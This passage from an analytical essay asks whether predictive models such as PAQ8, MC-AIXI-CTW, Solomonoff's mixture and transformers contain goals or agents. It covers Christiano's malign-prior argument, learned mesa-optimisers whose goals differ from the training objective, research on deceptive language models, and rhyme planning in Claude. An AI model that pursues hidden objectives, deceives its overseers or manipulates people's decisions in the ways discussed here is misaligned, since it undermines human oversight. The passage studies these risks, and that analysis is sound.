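PAQ8 supports the central point of this view, because the escape plan it printed belonged to Verne's narrator. So a predictor can produce goal-directed text without having a goal. *Simulators* notes that, with unlimited examples, a simulator's rule could come from counting what follows every possible starting condition, as in an n-gram model with a very large n. Calling a language model a simulator therefore leaves open whether it contains the representations that Andreas describes.

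Shanahan and colleagues go further, saying that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own. PAQ8 can't support this claim about transformers, because training could give a transformer features that nobody chose, possibly including a goal. The twenty-questions example doesn't settle it either, since a system could have a goal without choosing an object. *Simulators* argues from what training rewards, and explicitly leaves open whether a trained network might acquire another objective. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the distinction matters less once a role-played character can send emails or use other tools.

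### When predicting is harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues that a language model can be more capable than the people it imitates, because predicting what somebody will write can be much harder than writing it. Comparing the model to an actor may suggest that those people set a limit on its ability.

Predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose an author multiplies two primes and writes "8633 = 89 × 97". A predictor that has read "8633 =" has to factor the number to be confident about what comes next, while the author only had to multiply. If the primes are small, the predictor could memorise all the products. If they are hundreds of digits long, an author with a computer could still write such lines easily, but no known method would let a predictor on an ordinary computer complete them in a reasonable time. Similarly, predicting exactly which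 error a person will make may require a detailed model of that person, even though making the error takes no skill.

The argument correctly shows that the training objective doesn't cap a predictor at human ability, but not how far a given network will get. PAQ8 minimises the same loss and would face the same penalty on "8633 =", but it can't factor numbers. One reply to Yudkowsky uses the example of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the other's next move in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the code, but a program that wins a third of its games has done nothing impressive. A network with limited computation may do better to use it on predictable text and accept the loss on the rest.

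Karvonen's chess network is a modest example of a predictor with more ability than its output shows. After random opening moves, it played like a beginner, but changing its activations more than doubled its win rate. The network was still weaker than the average player in its training data, so the result is not evidence that prediction produced more skill than the players had.

### A fair test for counting

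The false-belief passages would be easy to test on a model like infini-gram, which would almost certainly fail. The passage ends with "John looks for the book in the" whether or not he saw the move. If the longest match in the corpus lies within that sentence, the model gives the same probabilities for both versions and gets exactly one right, scoring 50 per cent. The failure would mainly show that the relevant event is outside the model's window.

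PAQ8 would be a fairer choice, because its counts and mixing weights reflect all the data it has processed. One could train it and a transformer on the same chess games, with similar amounts of computation, and then test how well each detects the players' skill. The test for PAQ8 could follow Knoll and de Freitas, who trained a separate copy on each of 20 internet discussion groups and assigned every new post to the group whose copy compressed it best. They assigned 92.4 per cent of posts correctly, although the posts still had their "From" and "Subject" lines, which may have helped. For chess, one could train one copy on games by players rated below 1550 and another on games by players rated above 2050. The benchmarks would be the 90.5 per cent from Karvonen's probe and the 69.3 per cent from a random network.

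Sorting games correctly would show that counts can be used to detect skill, but not that PAQ8 uses this information when predicting moves. Testing that would require training a single copy on all the games, then running it on pairs of games that reach the same position with the same last few moves, one through strong play and the other through weak play. If it predicted stronger moves after strong play than after weak play, researchers could swap the mixing weights between the two sessions and check whether the predicted moves became stronger or weaker, much as Karvonen did with activations.

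A test for authors could work the same way, using long passages by two writers, each followed by the same paragraph. The passages would need to share a subject and contain no names, or the program could succeed by matching topics. If PAQ8 passed, an effect of authorship on a transformer's predictions would no longer by itself be evidence of learned features. A test for beliefs needs a further control, such as the question about the character who moved the object, because a program could learn that someone in the story doesn't know about the move without keeping track of who it is.

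## A compressor given a goal: the MC-AIXI-CTW agent

The rock-paper-scissors program built on PAQ8 looks only one round ahead. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that also chooses actions using a compressor but plans several steps ahead. It makes predictions with context-tree weighting and searches for actions that lead to high predicted reward. The agent learned small games and mazes without being told the rules.

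### The rule it approximates

At each step, the agent takes an action a and receives a percept x, which consists of an observation and a reward r. Let ρ(x | ha) be the predictor's probability for x after the history h and the action a. The highest total reward the agent can expect over the next m steps is

V_m(h) = max_a Σ_x ρ(x | ha) [r + V_(m−1)(hax)],

with V_0 = 0. This calculation is called expectimax, because it alternates between an average over possible percepts and a maximum over actions.

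One of the test games shows why looking ahead matters. The opponent in this version of rock-paper-scissors repeats rock whenever it has just won with rock, and otherwise plays at random. A win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. Against a random move, rock, paper and scissors all have an expected reward of zero. But scissors loses to rock one time in three, and the opponent then repeats rock, which the agent can beat with paper. Over two rounds, the expected reward is therefore 1/3 of a point for starting with scissors and zero for starting with rock or paper. The best strategy averages 0.25 points per round, while a player who looks only one round ahead and breaks ties at random averages 0.1.

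AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, applies expectimax to Solomonoff's universal mixture, extended to include actions. Its choice at time t is

a_t = argmax_(a_t) Σ_(x_t) … max_(a_(t+m)) Σ_(x_(t+m)) [r_t + … + r_(t+m)] Σ_ρ 2^(−K(ρ)) ρ(x_1 … x_(t+m) | a_1 … a_(t+m)).

The last sum includes every computable environment ρ, and K(ρ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ρ, so simple environments get the most weight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all environments with these weights, although AIXI does not earn the most reward in every environment. No computer can evaluate the rule exactly.

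MC-AIXI-CTW replaces the sum over all environments with context trees of limited depth. It also samples possible futures instead of adding them all up. Without sampling, looking nine steps ahead in tic-tac-toe, with nine actions and 19,683 possible observations, would mean considering about 10^47 futures.

### One decision

The program writes each action into the history as bits so that predictions can depend on it, but the trees don't predict those bits or keep counts of them. Each bit of the percept has its own tree. In the rock-paper-scissors game, the action, the opponent's move and the reward take two bits each. The percept consists of the opponent's move and the reward, so there are four trees. A 32-bit context covers about five rounds.

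Suppose the last round was a draw and the search tries scissors first. It adds the bits for scissors to the history, then draws each bit of the next percept at random, using the probability from the trees. The result might be rock and a reward of −1. The search updates the trees as if this had happened, picks another action, and continues until it has simulated four rounds. It then adds up the rewards, uses the total to update the average for each action it tried, and restores the trees to their earlier state.

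Later simulations use these averages. At a history h where the search has already tried every action, it picks the action with the highest value of

V̂(ha) / (m(β − α)) + C √(ln T(h) / T(ha)).

V̂(ha) is the average total reward after action a, and β and α are the largest and smallest possible rewards. T(h) is the number of visits to h, T(ha) is the number of times the search has tried a there, and C is a constant. The second term steers the search toward actions it has tried less often. After 100 visits to h, with C = 1, the term is 0.28 for an action tried 60 times and 0.68 for one tried ten times. Once a simulation goes beyond the histories the search has stored, it picks actions at random.

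After 5,000 simulations, which took 2.5 seconds, the agent plays the action whose simulations had the highest average reward. This is scissors if the trees have learned the opponent's bias. The agent then receives the real percept, updates its counts permanently and starts the next decision. During learning, it also plays some random moves because such a short search often misses the value of gathering information.

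### What it learned

Veness and colleagues tested the agent in nine domains. They stopped the learning at various points and measured the average reward over 5,000 steps without random exploration. The table shows how much experience the agent needed to get close to the best possible result in six of the domains. The last column is for a simpler planner that tries each first action but chooses all later ones at random.

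| Domain | Steps of experience | Reward per step, tree search | Reward per step, simpler planner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The simpler planner does nearly as well in most domains, so most of the difficulty there lies in learning to predict. Extended Tiger is the clear exception. A tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The agent can listen for the tiger while seated, with 85 per cent accuracy, but must stand up before opening a door. Finding the gold earns 30 points and finding the tiger loses 100, so opening a door at random loses 35 points on average. A planner that assumes its later actions will be random therefore tends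 to undervalue standing up, even when it has good evidence about which door is safe.

Kuhn poker uses three cards and allows a single bet. The opponent plays a game-theoretically optimal strategy, which limits the second player to an average of 1/18 of a point per round, and the agent came close to this. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent moves randomly. A win is worth 2 points and takes at least three moves, so the agent could not average more than 0.67 points per move even if it won every game. It loses 3 points for an illegal move. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), an earlier version of the work, reports that learning to avoid illegal moves was the main difficulty. A context tree can't skip over bits to check a particular square, so it probably has to learn that the same move is illegal separately for many boards.

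The agent matched or beat two earlier methods, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every comparison Veness and colleagues made. U-Tree divides histories into states when the rewards that follow them differ. It did well in most domains, but its statistical tests were so slow that it could complete only about 50,000 steps in two days. Active-LZ uses a predictor based on Lempel–Ziv compression, the family that includes gzip. It learned slowly, and in rock-paper-scissors it was still below the optimum after 100 million rounds. It couldn't run on tic-tac-toe in a reasonable time because it had to list every possible percept at each step.

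The largest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could see only nearby walls, any food or ghosts in its line of sight, and a rough signal of how close food was. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and its score rose with experience and search time. But it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts nearby. It searched only four moves ahead, and its 96-bit context covered fewer than four past moves, so it probably had little basis for choosing a direction.

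Veness and colleagues also say that the agent hadn't learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, as good human players do. But they list rewards only for eating food and clearing the maze, with penalties for moving, hitting walls and getting caught. Since eating a ghost earns no direct reward, the agent's failure to chase ghosts may be partly due to its goal rather than a lack of skill.

### Changing the goal

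The agent's knowledge is in the counts in its context trees, its objective is in the reward signal, and the search selects its actions. The trees also predict the reward, but they treat its bits like any others. Predicting a defeat lowers the log loss as much as predicting a win equally well.

As with the PAQ8 player, a designer can therefore change the goal without changing the prediction algorithm. If rock-paper-scissors rewarded draws instead of wins, the best response to an opponent sure to play rock would be rock, not paper. The counts for the opponent's moves would still be useful, but the trees would have to relearn the reward bits.

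Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran agents of this kind with different goals in a maze, using predictors designed for mazes instead of context trees. A dispenser gave a reward of 100 points with a probability of 0.75 at each step. The agents that sought reward mostly stopped exploring after about 150 steps. Another agent used the same kind of predictor and search, but its utility was how much each percept reduced its uncertainty about the maze. It found the dispenser, ignored it, and had explored more than 90 per cent of the maze by step 440.

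### A language model in a loop

Coding assistants also have an outer program. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes one that takes a user's request, samples a language model, runs the model's tool calls, adds the results to the prompt, and samples again. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), the loop can work with different language models.

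The Codex loop doesn't calculate a reward or search for the action that maximises one. MC-AIXI-CTW would still maximise predicted reward if its trees were untrained, although its predictions would be useless, whereas the Codex loop with an untrained network would have nothing that favoured one outcome over another. The user's request may state a goal, but the tendency to pursue it has to come from what the model has learned about goal-directed authors or from later training.

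The two systems also select actions differently. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI's actions "are not sampled from its belief distribution", whereas a language model's usually are. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can hurt performance, using a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses.

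Suppose a predictor has learned from players who choose at random. A quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. When the prompt specifies a win, the predictor correctly gives a first diamond a probability of only 1/3. Sampling from it wins two thirds of the time, because after a first diamond it always continues with diamonds. Expectimax would choose three diamonds and always win. The sampled predictor chooses its first move as if an average player would make the later ones, much like the simpler planner in Extended Tiger.

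Douglas and colleagues prove that such a predictor approaches the best policy when it is repeatedly retrained on its own actions. In the card game, conditioning on a win each time raises the probability of a first diamond from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. After this training, the predictor itself makes a choice that expectimax would otherwise make in the outer program.

They also describe a predictor trained on the trades of an expert with private information. In the training data, every purchase comes before a profit, so the predictor predicts a profit even after a purchase it chose at random. MC-AIXI-CTW avoids this error because it learns from its own actions, which use no information outside its recorded history.

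### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Someone watching MC-AIXI-CTW play Pac-Man could reasonably conclude that the system seeks food, but would be wrong to conclude that its predictor does. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes a similar argument about language models that deceive after researchers give them an objective. Their behaviour is compatible with an objective that comes entirely from outside the model, and none of the experimental designs tested in the paper could show that the model had a deceptive objective of its own.

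Behaviour may not even reveal the goal of the whole system. In the biased rock-paper-scissors game, three agents whose goals are to win, to draw and to lose should all play scissors whenever the opponent's move is random. They play differently only after losing to rock, when the first chooses paper, the second rock and the third scissors. In the maze, Aslanides and colleagues also tested an agent whose utility was the log loss of its own predictor, so it searched for surprises. With one of the predictors, it stayed at the dispenser because the random payouts were the only thing it still couldn't predict. A reward-seeking agent with that predictor also stays there. If the dispenser always paid out, the two agents would behave differently, because the surprise-seeking one would have no reason to stay.

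Mistaken predictions can also look like preferences. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, gives the example of a safe action that gives a reward half the time and a second action that gives the same reward nine times in ten. The predictor wrongly gives the second action only a one-in-ten chance of reward. If the training data contain only the safe action, the predictor can have the lowest possible loss on them despite this error. The planner will then always choose the safe action, which an observer might take for caution. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) calls such attributions "very underdetermined" for language models, because their beliefs and goals are both uncertain. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore proposes judging an agent's behaviour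 relative to its internal beliefs as well as the facts.

Anyone can settle these questions for MC-AIXI-CTW by reading the code, because it keeps the predictor, the reward and the search separate. A language model has no such marked boundaries and uses the same weights to predict actions and their results. As with PAQ8, the absence of a goal in the context trees is not evidence that a transformer lacks one.

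Even in this agent, prediction and action selection are not always separate. In a preliminary experiment, Veness and colleagues trained a second context-tree predictor on the actions chosen by the search, then used it in place of random moves in the simulations. This improved the agent's performance in the cheese maze. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) discusses Self-AIXI, an extreme version of this idea in which a model of the agent's own behaviour replaces the tree search.

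An agent that sampled its moves from that second predictor alone would probably head for the cheese, without any reward signal or search. But the predictor's counts would reflect only the search's past choices. In rock-paper-scissors, a predictor trained on a winning agent's moves would play paper when the opponent was certain to play rock. If the rules changed so that draws earned the highest reward, the full agent would switch to rock once its trees had learned the new rewards. The predictor alone would keep playing paper until it had been trained on enough of the agent's new choices.

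## Solomonoff induction and the agents it may contain

The context trees in MC-AIXI-CTW replace a much larger mixture, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 and which AIXI uses for its predictions. Solomonoff's mixture, also called the universal prior, combines the predictions of all possible programs and would be the ideal compressor if anyone could run it. Some researchers argue that it would contain reasoning agents that distort its predictions for their own ends, even though nobody gave the predictor a goal.

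### A mixture of all programs

Suppose a universal computer, which can run any program, reads its program from a series of fair coin flips. The probability that its output begins with the string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)).

The sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and program lengths are in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program has a weight of about 1/1,000,000, so the shortest programs have the most weight. As in context-tree weighting, the probability of a next symbol is the value of M for x with that symbol appended, divided by M(x).

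Suppose only three programs print output that begins with 0101. The 10-bit and 15-bit programs print 0 next, and the 12-bit program prints 1. Their weights are in the ratio 32 to 1 to 8, so M gives 0 a probability of 33/41, or about 80 per cent. If the next symbol is 1, only the 12-bit program remains.

If an N-bit program generates the data, a predictor that always picks the more probable bit under M makes at most N mistakes. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining programs' weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2^(−N), because the correct program always remains.

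A similar bound holds for random sources. If μ is the true source and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for it, M(x) is at least about 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x). Compressing with M therefore takes at most about K(μ) bits more than compressing with the true probabilities, however long the file is. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) gives Solomonoff's own version of the bound, which limits the squared differences between M's probabilities and the true ones. Their expected total, over all possible symbols at every step of an infinite sequence, is at most K(μ) ln 2, so the differences must shrink towards zero.

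Context-tree weighting is also a weighted mixture, but it mixes only suffix trees, which give the probabilities of the next symbol after each recent context. On the even process, context-tree weighting with contexts of at most ten symbols loses at least 0.008 bits per symbol compared with an observer who tracks the hidden state. That is about 8,000 bits over a million symbols, and the total keeps growing. If the shortest program for the even process is 200 bits long, M loses only about 200 bits in total.

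Nobody can compute M exactly. Some programs print part of x and then keep running without printing anything more, and no general method can tell which of them will eventually print the rest. Running more programs for longer and adding up the weights of those that print x gives a total that rises towards M(x), but there is no way to know how far below M(x) it still is.

M also depends on the choice of computer, because a program can be short in one language and long in another. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) cites theorems showing that switching computers changes the shortest program length by at most a constant, which can be large. A common reply is that the mixtures for different computers converge as data accumulate. Another is that computable approximations can replace M. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these replies conflict, because computable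 approximations don't always converge.

### Christiano's argument

M includes every program, so it includes programs that simulate agents, if any computer can simulate one. The dispute is about how much weight these programs have. In his 2016 essay *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that they could have most of the weight when somebody uses M for an important decision.

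Suppose people record a sequence of bits from a camera and use M to predict the rest. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Cole Wyeth, 2025) calls their world Predictoria. A program can predict the bits by simulating Predictoria's physics and reading the simulated camera. The laws of physics may be short, but this camera program is fairly long because it must also specify where the camera is, when to start reading and how to turn the camera's state into bits.

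Another program simulates Adversaria, Wyeth's name for a different world with simple laws, and prints what happens at some easily described location. M doesn't penalise slow programs, so the simulation can run until life evolves and spreads. The program doesn't need to describe the inhabitants, because they arise from the laws and starting conditions.

Adversaria's inhabitants may discover that their laws are simple and conclude that events at certain locations affect predictions made with M. If they care about what happens in other worlds, they have a reason to control those locations. They could look for worlds where somebody uses M to make important decisions, choose Predictoria, and reproduce the bits from its camera at those locations. As long as the bits match, the Adversaria program keeps its weight. Before an important decision, the inhabitants could switch to false bits that lead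 the people in Predictoria to do what Adversaria wants.

Christiano guesses that such programs make up more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight of all programs that do anything interesting. He also argues that their share tends to grow with more data. The inhabitants try to reproduce the distribution of data that people feed into M when making important decisions, and no predictor has a lower average log loss on such data than that distribution. His argument depends on the inhabitants being able to estimate the distribution well and control what their program prints.

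In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu (2020) compares this to a version of Python in which every character must appear ten times in a row, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write a long program is to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and tell the computer to run it. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts the camera might work by simulating another world.

Xu also estimates the length of an Adversaria program based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules determine which cells on a grid live or die. He allows 6 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for the instruction to read a cell at regular intervals. The 6-byte figure depends on using a language in which the rules are unusually short. The 8-byte figure is a guess, since nobody has shown that any pattern in an 8-by-8 square leads to intelligent life. Xu therefore gives a range of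 10 to 1,000 bytes.

These bytes don't yet identify the camera in Predictoria. Wyeth explains why Adversaria might need fewer bits to identify it than the camera program. Under M, the data could come from anywhere, including the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, not just from a predictor's sensors. The camera program has to pick out the camera from all these places, while the inhabitants of Adversaria consider only data that somebody uses to make decisions. Xu guesses that they can ignore all but one in a million to one in a billion worlds, because they care only about people whose version of M favours Adversaria. Concentrating on important decisions gives another factor of 1,000. Together, these factors save 30 to 40 bits.

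David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) makes the argument without a mixture of programs. He imagines a highly intelligent predictor whose owners ask whether they would later approve of going to war with their neighbours. The predictor concludes that it is probably in a simulation, because a civilisation could run millions of simulations of such a moment using few resources. It then predicts what the simulators would show it, which may favour the neighbours. In this version, the danger comes from a predictor that can reason about simulators and predicts only what it will observe. Matolcsi thinks the problem probably doesn't matter in practice for now.

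### What the objections would have to show

One objection is that an Adversaria program could easily be longer than one that describes the camera directly, because it needs a world, a rule for reading bits from it and a way of settling on this particular camera. The inhabitants also can't see which events in their world the program prints. Xu replies that they could send the same message through many likely locations at once, and that the camera program needs a complicated reading rule too. The objection therefore holds only if the whole Adversaria program, including the inhabitants' choice of target and location, is longer than the camera program. Nobody has calculated either length, and a program 20 bits shorter gets about a million times the weight.

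The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raises a different objection, about computation, in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* The inhabitants of a computable world can't compute M or simulate anyone who uses M itself. They can simulate people who use a practical approximation, but such a method would probably favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe is slow. If the approximation does run Adversaria's program, the inhabitants' simulation of Predictoria contains a slower copy of themselves. They may then have produced their output long before their simulation reaches the moment when somebody reads it.

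A commenter on nostalgebraist's post replies that an expert can manipulate a government without simulating it, by guessing which signals it trusts. The objection holds only if no such shortcut is good enough for the inhabitants of Adversaria. M being uncomputable doesn't establish this, since people reason about M without computing it. The objection is stronger for approximations of M that somebody might actually run, because a limit on running time could rule out any program in which life must first evolve.

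Such a limit wouldn't rule out every program with a goal. One commenter on Wyeth's essay proposes mixing only programs up to a fixed length and running time, and notes that a similar error bound holds. Another replies that a goal-directed program could predict well almost all the time and make its errors when they help it. The bound limits the total error but not when the errors happen. A bound of 1,000 bits, for example, allows a hundred predictions that each give the correct outcome only one chance in a thousand. One would need to show that no goal-directed program fits within the limits, or that fast programs without goals greatly outweigh those with them.

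Other objections are that the inhabitants might not care about other worlds, might prefer to use their computing power for something else, or might push the predictions in the opposite direction from inhabitants of different worlds. Xu replies that one simple world may outweigh all the others, because weight falls exponentially with program length. Showing that most civilisations would not try is not enough, because if one in a thousand does, the effect is the same as adding only 10 bits to the program length. To cancel an advantage of 30 to 40 bits, the share that tries would have to be between one in a billion and one in a trillion.

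Wyeth lists further requirements, such as that life in Adversaria evolves fairly early, because a very late time may take many bits to specify. Adversaria also loses weight whenever an important moment passes without interference, because this rules out the versions that would have interfered then. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that M probably isn't dangerous in practice. That guess seems reasonable because the argument needs many uncertain steps to all hold, but it is still a judgement, since the outcome depends on program lengths that nobody knows.

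### Why context trees contain no agents

None of this applies to context-tree weighting, because a suffix tree is only a table. It doesn't run anything, and its only record of the past is the last few symbols, so no world can develop inside it, however much data it processes.

A large enough tree could reproduce an agent's behaviour, but only by storing its response to every recent history separately. With the usual weights for binary data, the tree that uses every ten-bit context has a weight of 2^(−1,023), because it branches 1,023 times. M would give a 200-bit program with the same behaviour a weight of 2^(−200), however many responses it produces.

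Good compression doesn't by itself bring agents into a predictor. If the next symbol depends only on the last few, Solomonoff's mixture M and context-tree weighting eventually make almost the same predictions. Context-tree weighting may use more bits in total because it has to estimate the probabilities for each context, but this gap grows only with the logarithm of the file's length. Christiano's argument depends on which hypotheses are in the mixture, so it applies to M, which includes programs that simulate inhabited worlds, but not to context-tree weighting. It also doesn't apply to PPM and infini-gram, because they predict from stored text or counts.

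It is harder to tell whether transformers and cmix's LSTM could contain agents, because training can give them computations that nobody chose. Xu notes that Christiano makes roughly the same argument about neural networks. But a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, far too little to simulate a world long enough for life to evolve, so any agent inside it would have to arise more directly from training.

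### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to bring networks closer to M by training them on the output of random programs. They wrote the programs in a small language with seven instructions, gave each one 200 memory cells, and stopped it after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols. They trained each network on 64 million sequences with the usual log loss.

In theory, this training produces a limited version of M. If the programs come from coin flips, the share of outputs that begin with x approaches the total weight of the programs that print x within the limits. A network that reached the lowest possible loss would therefore make the same predictions as the limited mixture. It would approach M itself only if the limits, the network and the amount of data all grew without bound.

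The ideal loss is unknown for random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on sources for which context-tree weighting is optimal. On sequences of 256 bits, the largest transformer matched the loss of context-tree weighting, and the largest LSTM came close. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the LSTMs still did well but the transformers failed. The transformers had learned to approximate context-tree weighting well only at the lengths they had trained on, although the algorithm itself works at any length.

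For the random programs, the researchers compared the networks' loss with an upper bound on the ideal loss. If a 50-bit program prints a sequence, M encodes the sequence in at most 50 bits. All the networks had a lower loss than the bounds, although they never saw the programs. But many other programs may print the same sequence, so the ideal loss could be much lower than the bound, and the result doesn't show how close the networks came to the ideal.

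Training on random programs also helped the networks on other data. Transformers became slightly more accurate on a set of 15 tasks that included arithmetic and reversing strings, while LSTMs benefited most on the sources suited to context-tree weighting. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks are as general as M, and they note that random programs rarely resemble the tasks people care about. The training programs were limited to 1,000 steps, or five for each memory cell, so they certainly contained no civilisations.

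A network very close to M on average could still be far from it in rare cases. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study predictors whose expected loss over a whole sequence is at most η bits above the ideal. The weighted average of the extra prediction error over all sources is at most a constant times η, but the error for a single source with weight w can be of order η/w.

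Li and Teng's proof takes an opening to which M assigns a very low probability and replaces the predictions after it with coin flips. If the opening has a probability of one in a billion, a predictor could make a million coin-flip predictions after it and still have an expected loss at most a thousandth of a bit above the ideal. A source that always begins with this opening would receive all of these coin-flip predictions. The result shows which errors are compatible with a low average loss, but not whether trained networks make them. These errors can also occur without an agent causing them. The result supports training on more examples of rare but important sources. If the weight w of such a source rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand, η/w falls from a million to one.

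## Planning and optimisation inside trained predictors

A transformer does too little computation per token to simulate a world in which agents evolve, but training could still produce a planner directly. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. If a network learns to do this in training, they call it a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser.

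There are then two optimisers. Gradient descent searches for weights that give a low loss, and the trained network searches for outputs that meet its own objective. These objectives can differ. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and researchers could tell which only by testing it in a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red.

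The definition concerns a system's internal algorithm, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did the searching. MC-AIXI-CTW does search for actions with high predicted reward, but Veness and colleagues wrote the search themselves, so it isn't a learned optimiser.

### Does an optimiser have to search?

Suppose a system has to find the number x that makes 10x − x² as large as possible. It could try many values, adjust one value until the result stops increasing, use calculus to get 5 directly, or look up the answer in a table. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, describes a similar continuum from brute-force search to lookup tables in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. He sees no obvious place to draw a line, and argues that two systems that steer equally well towards a bad outcome are equally worrying, whether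 or not they search.

Demski thinks systems without search may still be a concern, because a realistic network compresses its strategies instead of listing them, and a compressed strategy may generalise in the wrong direction. He is replying to the usual argument for worrying less, that a network seems unlikely to memorise good strategies for a goal it was never trained on. His broader definition covers any highly competent system, as Richard Ngo objected. Demski responded by excluding totally "myopic" systems, though he wasn't sure how to define the term.

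Demski also considers a definition that requires an explicit goal but not a search. A system that fits this definition would represent its goal separately from its knowledge of the world and combine the two when choosing. Its mistakes could serve the same wrong goal in many unrelated situations, whereas a system with only habits has little reason to err in one consistent direction. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce a coherent objective, but concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

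### What next-token training rewards

A transformer's activations at one position help predict the next token, but every later position can also use them through attention. Training therefore adjusts the computation at each position partly to reduce the loss on later tokens. If storing a likely rhyme at the end of a line lowers the loss eight words later, training can reinforce this even if it makes the prediction of the next word slightly worse.

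Anticipating a later word can also help a network predict the words before it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example "Someone who handles financial records is", which continues with "an accountant". To predict "an" instead of "a", a network needs some idea of the noun. The writer presumably had the noun in mind, so the network predicts better if it can infer what the writer was about to say.

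As *Simulators* argues, none of this rewards a network for making the text easier to predict. Suppose a writer is equally likely to continue in either of two ways, one of which leads to much more predictable text. If the network gives each continuation a probability of one half, its expected loss is one bit. If it gives the more predictable one 0.9, its expected loss rises to about 1.74 bits. The training text is fixed, so this doesn't make the later text any easier to predict.

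*Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, a dialogue between habryka and dxu, discusses a model working on a problem too long for its context window. The model would do better if it restated the problem now and then to keep it in context. A network that imitates people will do this only as often as people do, but habryka expects that a few hundred to a thousand examples of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach it to restate the problem when needed.

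This argument about incentives can't rule out that a trained network has the goal of making text predictable. On fixed text, a network with that goal could make exactly the same predictions as one without it, and both would then have the same loss.

The argument also leaves open how much planning can happen in a single forward pass, which is one run through the network's layers. In the dialogue, habryka doubts that there is room for a general search, because most searches repeat their steps many times. dxu points to AlphaZero, whose network outputs probabilities only for the next move. The network learned those probabilities by imitating a search through future positions, so it probably looks further ahead internally. A language model similarly imitates people who planned what they wrote.

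The pressure to plan may be weak, however. If a network fails to predict "an", its loss rises only for that one token, and the training text then supplies "an" anyway. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that networks may learn to plan only after they have used up simpler ways of reducing the loss.

### A rhyme before the line begins

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completed a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see how the model produced the rhyme, the researchers trained a second network to approximate part of its computation using 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single recognisable concept.

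The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model began the second line. They had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

In another test, they suppressed both words and activated a feature for "green", which changed the ending only when they did it at the line break. They also activated "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases. After a line about the moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The rest of the line fits the new word, so the intervention changed more than the ending.

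In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers found features for planned words for only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some plans, or the model doesn't always plan. The model had received further training after pretraining, so the result doesn't show what next-token prediction alone produces.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add in *What's the plan?* that nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce the finding, because the model is closed. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base models, using a simpler intervention. They took the average difference in a model's activations between first lines with two different rhymes, multiplied it by 1.5, and added it to the activations at a single token at the end of a new first line. In one example, this changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

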